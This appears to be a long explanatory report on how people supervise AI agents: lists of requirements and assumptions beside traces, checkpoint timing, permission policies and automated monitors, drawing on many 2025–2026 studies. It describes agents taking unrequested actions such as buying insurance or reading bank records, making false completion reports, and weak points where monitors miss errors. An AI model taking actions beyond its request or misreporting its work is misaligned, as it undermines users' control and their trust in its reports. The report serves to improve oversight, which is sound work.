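The plan is the only one of these substitutes that a supervisor can use before the work begins, so it is the best one for catching a misread requirement. But it has to state how the agent interprets the important words, and a list of steps often doesn't. A plan is much less useful for catching assumptions, because agents make many of them when something unexpected happens during the work. A final report that mentions obstacles and estimates is more useful for those, and the action log can confirm which facts the agent found. By the time the report arrives, however, other work may depend on the assumption.

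When an agent misreads a contract, the most dependable substitute for reading its reasoning is still a comparison with something outside the agent, such as the old service's replies. Skimming is more likely to reveal a mistake that looks odd, such as a missing file or unnecessary code, than a well-written sentence with the wrong meaning.

Like the full reasoning, these substitutes won't reveal an assumption the agent never noticed, such as the one about resident prices, unless the supervisor already suspects it. Even the action log can look correct, because it will show a real price from a real page.

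## Listing requirements and assumptions beside the trace

Plans, tests and final reports can leave out the decision a supervisor needed to see, while the full trace is more than most people will read. As a middle option, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put two short lists next to the trace, one of what the answer had to satisfy and one of what the agent had assumed, and linked each item to its evidence. They tested versions of this design in the second and third of their studies of Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent that priced the aquarium visit.

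### From a question mark to a verdict

Someone can usually list the requirements before the agent starts. In the final version of the display, each requirement has a green check mark if the agent met it, a yellow question mark if that is unknown, or a red X if the evidence contradicts it. Assumptions are decisions that affect the answer but are hard to predict, so they appear in the display after the run, without marks.

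Every item has small icons for the screenshots, text or code related to it. Clicking one scrolls the trace to the relevant part and highlights it. Another icon opens the website itself.

Suppose the agent reports that annual passes would save the aquarium family $130. "Covers four visits" has a green check mark, but "Uses the aquarium's price for a child's ticket" has a yellow question mark. A parent clicks the screenshot icon next to it and sees the ticket page the agent visited, with the $40 adult price highlighted and no child's price in view. The linked text reads, "The child price isn't listed, so I'll use half the adult price." The parent opens the website, finds a child's ticket for $30 further down the page and recalculates the saving as $170, not $130.

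The parent can check an assumption such as "The family lives outside Washington" without clicking on anything, because they already know whether it is true. But whoever writes the list has to notice the assumption, even if the agent didn't.

### Flowchart, citations or specification

The participants in the second study were 12 employees of a large technology company, eight of whom had taken part in the first. They imagined that they had given Magentic-UI a task and come back to find it finished. They then had to judge whether its answer was correct, or say that they had too little information to tell.

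The researchers compared three ways of summarising the trace. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display gave the answer and a short written justification, with underlined phrases that linked to screenshots. The specification display was an early version of the two lists, with each requirement ticked or unticked. The full trace was always available. Each participant judged three answers with each display, two of which were wrong.

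| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Average time on wrong answers | Average time on all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 seconds | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 294 seconds | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 542 seconds | 525 seconds |

The percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 verdicts, so the gap between the best and worst displays is six verdicts. Each display also had its own tasks, so the study can't rule out that the specification did best because its wrong answers were easier to recognise. The scoring also differed slightly. "Insufficient information" counted as a right verdict on both wrong answers shown with citations, but on only one of the two shown with each of the other displays.

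The specification was also the slowest. Some participants found it hard to follow without an account of what the agent had done, and they went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. But one participant ranked it first because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other displays made the result look more certain than it was. The researchers treated the study as exploratory and used it to choose a design for a fairer test.

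### A fairer test with 12 new participants

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the lists into the trace and recruited 12 new participants. Each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and the tasks assigned to each, so easier tasks couldn't favour either display. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

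The researchers reported effect sizes as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results and corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | With the lists | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
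| Time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence in all verdicts (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

Participants gave 37 correct verdicts out of 48 with the lists and 35 with the ordinary trace. The published averages imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came entirely from accepting two more correct answers. Those who recognised a wrong answer did so about 40 seconds sooner with the lists.

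The results for confidence are more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer (3.64) than when they accepted a correct one (5.05), so their doubts were a useful warning. With the lists, that difference disappeared (4.82 for wrong answers and 4.71 for correct ones). A parent who accepted the $130 would have felt about as sure as one who accepted the right figure.

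We can't conclude much from intervals this wide. The one for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study can't show whether the lists help. The interval for finding errors faster just includes zero. Only the interval for the rise in confidence about wrong answers excludes zero, and it barely does. That result is based on 11 verdicts with each display, and the calculation treats them as independent even though some people probably contributed more than one. The researchers also compared several subgroups, which makes it more likely that one result would stand out by chance. The result is a good reason to test any similar display for false confidence, but it doesn't prove that the lists cause it.

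### How a reasonable process persuades people

In the second study, the main reason people gave for accepting wrong answers was that the process looked reasonable. One participant wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical" and took this as a reason to believe the result. Participants recognised the fewest wrong answers with the flowchart, which showed the process most prominently.

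A reasonable process is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because an agent can follow one and still get a single step wrong. In one task, the agent had to find gyms that offered classes before 7 a.m. and were within 200 metres of a New York park. It reported that there were none, but there were three. An outline of searching for gyms, measuring distances and reading timetables looks just as sensible when the agent misses a timetable.

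Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and the process looks reasonable for 95% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones. An answer with a reasonable-looking process then has a 54% chance of being correct, barely better than the 50% chance for any answer. The process is more informative when it looks wrong. In a task about hikes recommended by people with children, one participant recognised an error because the process had no step for checking whether the reviewers had children. An outline can reveal a missing step, but not a step that the agent carried out badly.

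People may also check reasoning less carefully when they like its conclusion. In Park and colleagues' experiment on moral judgements, people who agreed more with the model's verdict were less likely to flag an error in its reasoning. The correlation was modest (−0.29), and it could also have arisen because people who spotted an error then agreed less.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested persuasion more directly in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave people who had finished high school answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems that most of the participants couldn't solve. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers.

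| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was correct | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this for the one-sided argument, but less clearly for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of correct answers and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Better evidence of persuasion is that people accepted 87% of the answers when they said the reasoning was helpful, although half of all the answers were wrong.

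Giving arguments on both sides led people to accept the fewest wrong answers. The difference compared with showing no arguments was only about seven verdicts in a hundred, so it may not hold up. If it does, it favours listing assumptions, which tells readers how an answer could be wrong. A list of met requirements is closer to a one-sided argument that the answer is right.

### What a green check mark can hide

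Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the check marks contributed to the false confidence. They made the lists and highlights by hand, and their rule was to follow the agent's account even when it was wrong, so they checked off any requirement the agent reported meeting.

The child's ticket shows how this can mislead. The question mark appeared because the agent said it couldn't find the price. If it had written only "Child ticket: $20", the same requirement would have had a green check mark, and the parent would have had less reason to click on it. One participant distrusted the marks because they didn't show degrees of confidence: "It just seems like it's 100% confident." Others relied on the mere presence of evidence. In the second study, one person accepted a wrong answer because the display "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of".

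People can also rely on a check mark instead of checking for themselves. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes university students who used an "expert-verified" label on AI-written study materials as a shortcut, which was reasonable because they knew the tutor who had done the checking. But the paper warns that people can go on trusting such a label after the checking has become cursory, and it recommends recording what was checked, by whom and when. A check mark on an agent's work could similarly show whether it is based on the agent's own statement, a page in the action log or a person's inspection.

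Nobody has tested the marks separately. The third study changed the lists, highlights, links and marks at once, so any of them could have raised people's confidence. Showing the same lists with and without the marks would help show whether the marks had this effect.

### The case for the lists

The researchers still think the design is an improvement. Linking a short list to the full record lets people choose where to look, instead of reading everything or relying on a summary that may hide the failed step. Participants relied heavily on the requirements, and in the third study they cited a reasonable process less often when they wrongly accepted an answer.

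The list can also include what a record of actions leaves out, such as information the agent never found or an option it didn't take. Showing small choices afterwards means the agent doesn't have to ask the supervisor about each one. One participant valued the assumptions because citations alone make people "go on the same path" as the agent.

The test probably undervalued the list of assumptions. Its tasks came from a benchmark with one accepted answer each, and where several answers were reasonable, the accepted one followed the easiest path. The agent usually took that path too. The agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington for a children's museum that showed all its prices on one page, but assumed that they didn't for the aquarium, where residents had to tick a box. Participants who questioned an assumption built into the accepted answer could only lower their accuracy.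 Several participants said that the assumptions would be more useful in everyday life than in the study, and three disagreed with some of those they saw.

Free access to the web may also have hidden a benefit of the lists, since many participants did the task themselves. Some said they wouldn't go to that much trouble at home. The lists might help more when people would otherwise only glance at the answer, although false confidence would also do more harm then. For a supervisor, the assumptions seem safer than the requirements, because the supervisor can check them against what they already know, and listing them doesn't imply that anything is correct.

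### If software had to write the lists

Careful researchers wrote the lists by hand and included what they thought a reader needed. A product would have to generate the lists automatically, which involves finding the evidence, noticing the assumptions and deciding which requirements the agent has met.

Finding the evidence behind an agent's answer looks feasible. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a system that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. In 96 runs, agents took about 12 steps on average, but a reader needed about three of them to check the answer. The system found 86.3% of the relevant pages, and 80.2% of the pages it picked were relevant. A page it missed could be the one that contradicts the answer. In a study with 14 people, those who completed a task correctly did so faster and with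 less effort when they used the system.

Noticing the assumptions is harder. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 100 real coding sessions in which a developer had objected to one of the agent's decisions, and cut each session off just before the objection. Eight language models were then asked to name the decision the developer needed to check. Their answers scored between 0.26 and 0.51, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how well they matched the real objection. Organising the session into linked groups of actions and evidence improved seven of the eight scores, but the best was only 0.52.

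Long sessions made the evidence harder to find. Without that extra organisation, three of the models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest sessions and 42% of the longest. These results may slightly understate what current models can do, because a model could name a different decision that also deserved attention, and the strongest models weren't included. Still, an automatic list would probably miss many of the assumptions that matter, and a short list might falsely reassure a supervisor. Two participants in the third study worried that the overview was incomplete when it showed few or no assumptions.

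Automatic check marks would sometimes appear beside requirements the agent hadn't met, which is the more dangerous kind of error. *VeriCUA* (2026) tested software that judges whether an agent operating a computer has completed its task. A judge built on a language model that can read screenshots wrongly passed between 15% and 28% of the failed tasks, depending on the environment. The paper's own system wrongly passed fewer because it inspects the application before deciding what to check, and gives no verdict when its findings are inconclusive. The yellow question mark is for these inconclusive cases, but a designer who wants tidy lists of green marks will be tempted to use it too little.

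*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) found a similar bias in a tool that checks claims in articles about data. The tool was right about 44 of 45 sound claims but only 12 of 29 misleading ones, and it labelled most of the other 17 "verified". Its users reached the right verdict on 15 of the 29, so they corrected few of its mistakes.

### Judging before seeing the marks

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest combining their display with cognitive forcing, designing a tool so that people must think before accepting its output. Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and deliberate pauses for this purpose.

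Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on AI advice with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants had to decide for themselves before they saw the suggestion and could then change their minds. Others had to ask for the suggestion or wait 30 seconds. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but they didn't eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

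The method doesn't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type something meaningless to get past the prompt. It also notes that earlier research on programmers covered individual code suggestions, not the large changes an agent makes in a long run.

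In the closest recent test, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. In three of the tasks, the plan contained a planted error. One group had to pick a step and say what the AI had assumed. Another had to consider what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

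People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, significantly fewer than those who considered a change or failure. But they didn't do significantly better than the group with no prompt, which is the comparison that matters when deciding whether to add one. An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks found that assumption prompts made accurate feedback less likely than no prompt did. It exactly reversed the order of the four groups and reversed which tasks were harder, so right and wrong may have been swapped in one of the analyses. Until somebody resolves this, the experiment can't show that asking about assumptions helps.

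The interviews give a better idea of how it might help. One participant skimmed a draft and didn't know how to begin checking it. When the prompt asked about assumptions, they went back to a step in the plan and realised the AI seemed to assume it had information the task hadn't supplied. However, participants rated the AI's work before any prompt appeared, so the experiment tested how they reconsidered an earlier judgement rather than how they judged the work independently.

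None of these studies had supervisors judge an agent's finished run before seeing an assessment of it. This would be easy to try with the two lists by hiding each mark until the reader chooses "met", "unknown" or "contradicted". If the agent had written only "Child ticket: $20", the parent would have to look for that price on the ticket page before the misleading green check mark appeared. Ten requirements at 40 seconds each would take nearly seven minutes, while participants in the third study spent four minutes or less on a typical answer. So it would make more sense to hide the marks only on requirements that could change what the family buys.

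## Choosing when to read and what to hand to automated readers

Even with a good display, a supervisor has to decide how often to look at it. A supervisor who reads too often wastes time, but the agent can build on its mistakes if no one checks often enough. Supervisors can also have a second model read everything and pass on only the passages that look wrong.

### A simple model of checkpoints

Suppose a manager reads an agent's reasoning after every k steps. Each reading takes r minutes, so reading costs r/k minutes per step. Each step has a chance p of introducing a mistake, and the agent then has to redo everything it did after the mistake, at w minutes per step. Mistakes are equally likely anywhere between two readings, so the agent builds on one for about k/2 steps before the manager finds it. The cost per step is therefore about

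r/k + pwk/2

Longer gaps between readings reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at

k = √(2r/pw)

If a reading takes 2 minutes, 2% of steps introduce a mistake and each step takes 1 minute to redo, k is about 14.

| Steps between readings | Reading per 100 steps | Rework per 100 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67 min | 3 min | 70 min |
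| 7 | 29 min | 7 min | 36 min |
| 14 | 14 min | 14 min | 28 min |
| 28 | 7 min | 28 min | 35 min |

The manager doesn't have to get the interval exactly right, since reading twice or half as often as the ideal is only about 25% worse. The best interval also grows more slowly than agents improve. An agent that makes a quarter as many mistakes still needs half as many readings.

This version assumes that the manager always notices a mistake. Suppose instead that they catch each existing mistake with chance q at every reading. Finding it then takes 1/q readings on average, the cost per step becomes r/k + pwk(2 − q)/(2q), and the best interval is

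k = √(2rq/(pw(2 − q)))

With q = 0.5, k falls to about 8, so a tired manager who catches half the mistakes should read about 12 times per 100 steps instead of 7. Even at the best interval, the total time lost rises from 28 to 49 minutes per 100 steps. The extra reading is also tiring, and if it lowers q to 0.25, the best interval is about 5 steps and the time lost is 75 minutes. At that point a break would probably help more than another reading.

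Few supervisors know their own q, but they could measure it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a test in which reviewers receive some deliberately wrong proposals, and the software blocks the proposed actions before they can do harm. Planting wrong lines in a trace would work the same way.

### Where the formula breaks down

The model assumes that every step is equally risky, that two mistakes rarely fall between the same two readings, that a mistake spoils all later work, and that corrections succeed. It also leaves out the time lost to needless questions. The assumption of a fixed reading time matters less than it might seem, because if longer stretches take longer to read, only the fixed part of r, such as the time spent finding one's place, affects the best interval.

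A more serious problem is that the model treats every reading as a fresh chance to notice a mistake. If the manager has forgotten about the gift cards, q is zero for the line about deleting accounts, so no reading schedule will help.

The formula also assumes that the agent can redo the work, but it can't unsend an email or restore a deleted account that has no backup. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends placing human checkpoints where intervention can still change the outcome. The agent also has to wait for an answer, or a rejection may arrive after it has acted. The manager should read before the deletion, regardless of the formula's result. They should also read near the start, when the agent is deciding what the request means and has little work to redo.

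### A test of checkpoint timing with 48 people

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a more detailed model and tested it. They first watched eight people use three existing agents. When a result looked wrong, people usually went back to the start of the record, searched for the first bad step, explained the problem and waited while the agent redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

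The model adds up the time these activities take and allows some steps to be riskier than others. It places checkpoints by working backwards from the last step. Like the simplest version above, it assumes people who inspect a step can tell whether it is correct.

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that took 8 to 16 steps to shop online, edit images or play a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

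Checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. They may therefore help with misread requirements, which often arise at the start. However, the errors in the experiment were mostly visible slips, such as fetching a tomato instead of an onion, and six of each person's seven trials contained one. A real supervisor has less reason to expect a mistake and may not recognise one.

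The agent's execution took up 78% of the average completion time, so much of the saving probably came from waiting less. Somebody who does other work while the agent runs would benefit less. Seven trials at the reported average would take nearly half an hour, but sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so participants may not have sat through all the execution time.

The agents in the experiment got 87.5% to 93% of steps right. In a separate simulation of a 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues found that an agent that got 99% of steps right needed only one check, at the end. For the same task, the simple formula gives a similar interval of about 14 steps. Checking every few steps therefore makes sense for unreliable agents but would be excessive for routine work by a reliable one.

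### Three ways of asking for permission

A person can still make a bad decision at a well-timed checkpoint. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 11 actions that the day's tasks required and 7 that went beyond them, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions.

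One group approved or refused every action. A second group was asked only about actions that a model had selected in advance. A third group set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
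| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Participants with standing rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Their difference from the group that had to approve or reject each action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but their difference from the group that relied on the model's selection did not. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When the assistant later asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed each action. The reason can't be determined from the study. Participants with standing rules felt about as much in control as the other groups.

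The model's selection is closer to what an automated reader does. It flagged all seven unrequested actions and only three others for review, yet people approved 46.1% of the unrequested ones. So passing the right cases to a person isn't enough if the person doesn't compare them with the original request.

Some approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller might want the insurance. Participants also weren't spending real money. Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them. Participants read short descriptions of actions, not the agent's reasoning, so the study is better evidence about decisions at checkpoints than about how people read reasoning.

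### Hedwig, an agent that learns when to ask

Fixed schedules and rules don't adapt to the person using them. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a coding agent that learns when to consult its developer. They first surveyed 21 users of coding agents, nearly all experienced programmers. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their understanding of the code. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

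Hedwig records what the developer approves, rejects and corrects, and how carefully they review changes. A small statistical model scores how safe it is to proceed with each proposed action, using 13 features that include the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, earlier approvals and refusals, and the agent's stated confidence. Hedwig proceeds silently if the score is above 0.90, proceeds but marks the action for later inspection if it is between 0.20 and 0.90, and stops to ask if it is below 0.20. Every decision by the developer adjusts the model. Strict rules, such as never editing a certain folder, apply whatever the score.

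Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small tasks with 11 file changes. They trained it on invented decisions from a cautious developer and a permissive one, and had Claude Opus 4.7 judge which changes each developer would want to review. It picked four for the cautious developer and none for the permissive one. For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code, which had written instructions to ask, asked about two of the four and no others. For the permissive developer, Hedwig asked four questions and Claude Code asked none.

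This was one run with no human users, so it shows only that the mechanism can produce different behaviour for different histories. According to the paper's explanation of the signs, training on the cautious developer, who had rejected every interface change, moved the weight on riskier kinds of change towards automatic approval. Either that explanation is mistaken or the training moved this weight in the wrong direction.

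Learning from approvals can also go wrong if a tired developer approves changes without reading them, because Hedwig may then treat similar changes as safe and ask less often. Hedwig records how carefully people review, which could limit this problem, but nobody has tested whether it does. A misunderstanding may also lead to a change that doesn't look risky. Defining "active customers" by logins takes one line of ordinary code, so a system that judges the change and not its meaning could easily let it through.

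### How a second model can read the trace

An automated reader can check every line, which a person usually can't. It is a second model that receives the request, the trace and the action log, preferably with a list of requirements in the supervisor's own words. It checks whether each step is supported and returns the doubtful passages, each with a reason and a link to the surrounding text. The supervisor reads those passages and decides what to do.

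The problems an automated reader can catch depend heavily on its list of requirements. If the manager asked only for a tidier database, the reader has no reason to object when the agent writes, "No orders since 2024, so I'll delete these accounts." Adding "keep everyone who holds a gift card" to the list lets the reader point out that the agent never checked for cards.

Suppose a session has 1,000 passages, 10 of which contain a mistake. The automated reader flags 8 of the 10, along with 5% of the sound passages, or about 50. The manager then has about 58 passages to read instead of 1,000, and about one in seven contains a mistake, compared with one in 100 in the full session. If the manager recognises three-quarters of the mistakes they see, they catch six. A tired manager who read everything and recognised half the mistakes would read about 17 times as much and catch five.

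The other two mistakes never reach the manager. A manager who read 50 random unflagged passages would have only about a 10% chance of finding either of them, but doing this over many sessions would let the manager estimate how much the automated reader misses.

### Misses and false alarms in 2026 tests

A catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows this with 400 simulated customer-service runs, 100 correct and 300 with one planted fault each, such as a refund without an eligibility check. A model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but also 33% of the correct ones. Many of its apparent catches were luck, because four of the six kinds of fault left the reply unchanged. The model couldn't have seen those faults, and it flagged the matching correct runs just as often.

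The same model flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the correct ones when it could read every step and had instructions to check each one. It still missed most of the invented promises that Mohammadi had added to replies. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged nearly every run, including correct ones.

With zero false alarms in 100 runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of real runs were faulty, little more than half of the flags would be right. These faults also broke a written procedure that the model had been given, which makes them easier to find than a misread word.

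*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges whether agents succeeded at web tasks. The system lists the criteria for success before it sees the run, because a model that has seen the run tends to fit its criteria to what the agent did. It then examines the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. Of the runs that people had judged failures, it passed 1% in one set and 8% in another, but it also failed nearly a third of the runs that people had judged successful.

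| Automated reader | Faulty runs it missed | Sound runs it didn't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi, request and reply only | 39% | 33% |
| Mohammadi, every step | 14% | 0% |
| Mohammadi, every step, smaller model | 1% | 100% |
| Rosset and colleagues, two sets of web runs | 1% and 8% | 32% and 31% |
| *VeriCUA*, three computer environments | 5% to 14% | 12% to 40% |

The last column for *VeriCUA* includes runs on which the system gave no verdict. The system decided 70% to 82% of runs and was right about 89% to 95% of those, so it makes sense to pass the undecided ones to a person. It also never accepts an agent's own statement as proof that a requirement has been met. That rule would have prevented some of the misleading green check marks in the aquarium example. The system rejected about 80% of false reports that a task was complete.

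Automated readers can help people notice failures. When Rosset and colleagues showed human judges an automated reader's reasoning, the judges changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded, nearly all from success to failure because the automated reader had identified something they had missed. Nobody independently checked the changed verdicts, though, so some judges may simply have been persuaded.

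### Mistakes that automated readers overlook

Simple monitoring rules, such as flagging suspicious sequences of actions, miss many errors of understanding. *Cadence* (2026) tested a monitor of this kind on a coding agent that failed 152 of 300 tasks. The monitor flagged nothing in 35 of those failures, where the agent had changed the wrong code, used faulty logic or fixed only part of the problem. These errors were hard to detect without examining the agent's reasoning.

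Models that read text also struggle when spotting a mistake takes judgement. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared three AI reviewers with people who had reviewed instruction files for agents. The AI reviewers raised only about 5% to 7% of the human concerns that they could check against facts, and at best 2.2% of those about whether an instruction should exist at all. The concerns that all three missed were usually worth raising, since authors had acted on 71% of those with a known outcome. The AI reviewers read instruction files, not traces, but "are these the right customers?" calls for similar judgement. In BOBA, too, agents that reviewed finished code did little better than chance.

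Sometimes an automated reader detects a problem but the finding never reaches a person. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee company. Human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in 100 test conversations, while the automated quality gate reported no failures. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model judging them had written notes about suspected bugs in 125. Its scoring form had no category for most of these bugs, so it filed problems with carts and confirmations under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the model's scores and reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks.

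Better routing would have brought more of these problems to a person, but it wouldn't have fixed everything, because the judge was weakest on defects that depended on several messages, such as a customer confirming an order proposed three messages earlier. Zhang and colleagues also didn't report how many of the 125 notes were right. If many were wrong, sending them all to a person would have given that person more text to skim.

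Nor can an automated reader find an assumption that is missing from the records it receives.

### Checking the automated reader

An automated reader that works well on one agent may do worse on another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the reader's error rates can depend on the traces, so a supervisor generally can't assume they will hold for a new agent. It recommends having people check a random sample. The sample has to include unflagged passages, because checking only flagged ones can reveal false alarms but not misses.

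People also make mistakes when they check an automated reader's work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's judgements of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct judgements. Even careful readers can find agents' traces hard to judge. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found that human annotators agreed only fairly well with each other on whether an agent had genuinely verified its work, and no better than they agreed with the automatic labels.

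*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes how a person without formal software training used coding agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice. She delegated most of the checking. One agent wrote the code, and others reviewed it in fresh conversations, much as the xv6 researchers used fresh agents to expose assumptions. For difficult decisions, she could ask models from several companies the same question. She approved each plan, tried features on a private copy of the platform and made the final decision to release them.

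This worked well for features she could see and try. The clearest failures involved things she could learn about only through other software, and they suggest that a person still has to check four things.

| What to check | What went wrong on the platform | The same question for an automated trace reader |
|---|---|---|
| Does the check measure the intended outcome? | Monitors recorded steps in the backup process without establishing that a usable backup existed | Does it compare "active" with the manager's meaning, or only with the agent's plan? |
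| Did it run? | An audit stopped running without reporting a failure | Did it read the whole trace, or only the part that fitted? |
| Are missing results visible? | A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned results | Can the manager tell "nothing wrong" from "no answer"? |
| What can it do by itself? | A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform | Can it only alert the manager, or can it also change the agent's work? |

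This is one case, reconstructed from two interviews and six months of records, and the operator had built both the platform and its checks. It can't show that the arrangement made the software safer. The reviewing agents also came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same kinds of errors.

Still, a manager could easily copy one of the operator's habits. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers, so she arranged for specific failures to be recreated to see whether the tests caught them. To check an automated reader, the manager could change "has a paid subscription" to "has logged in this year" in an old trace and see whether the reader flags the line.
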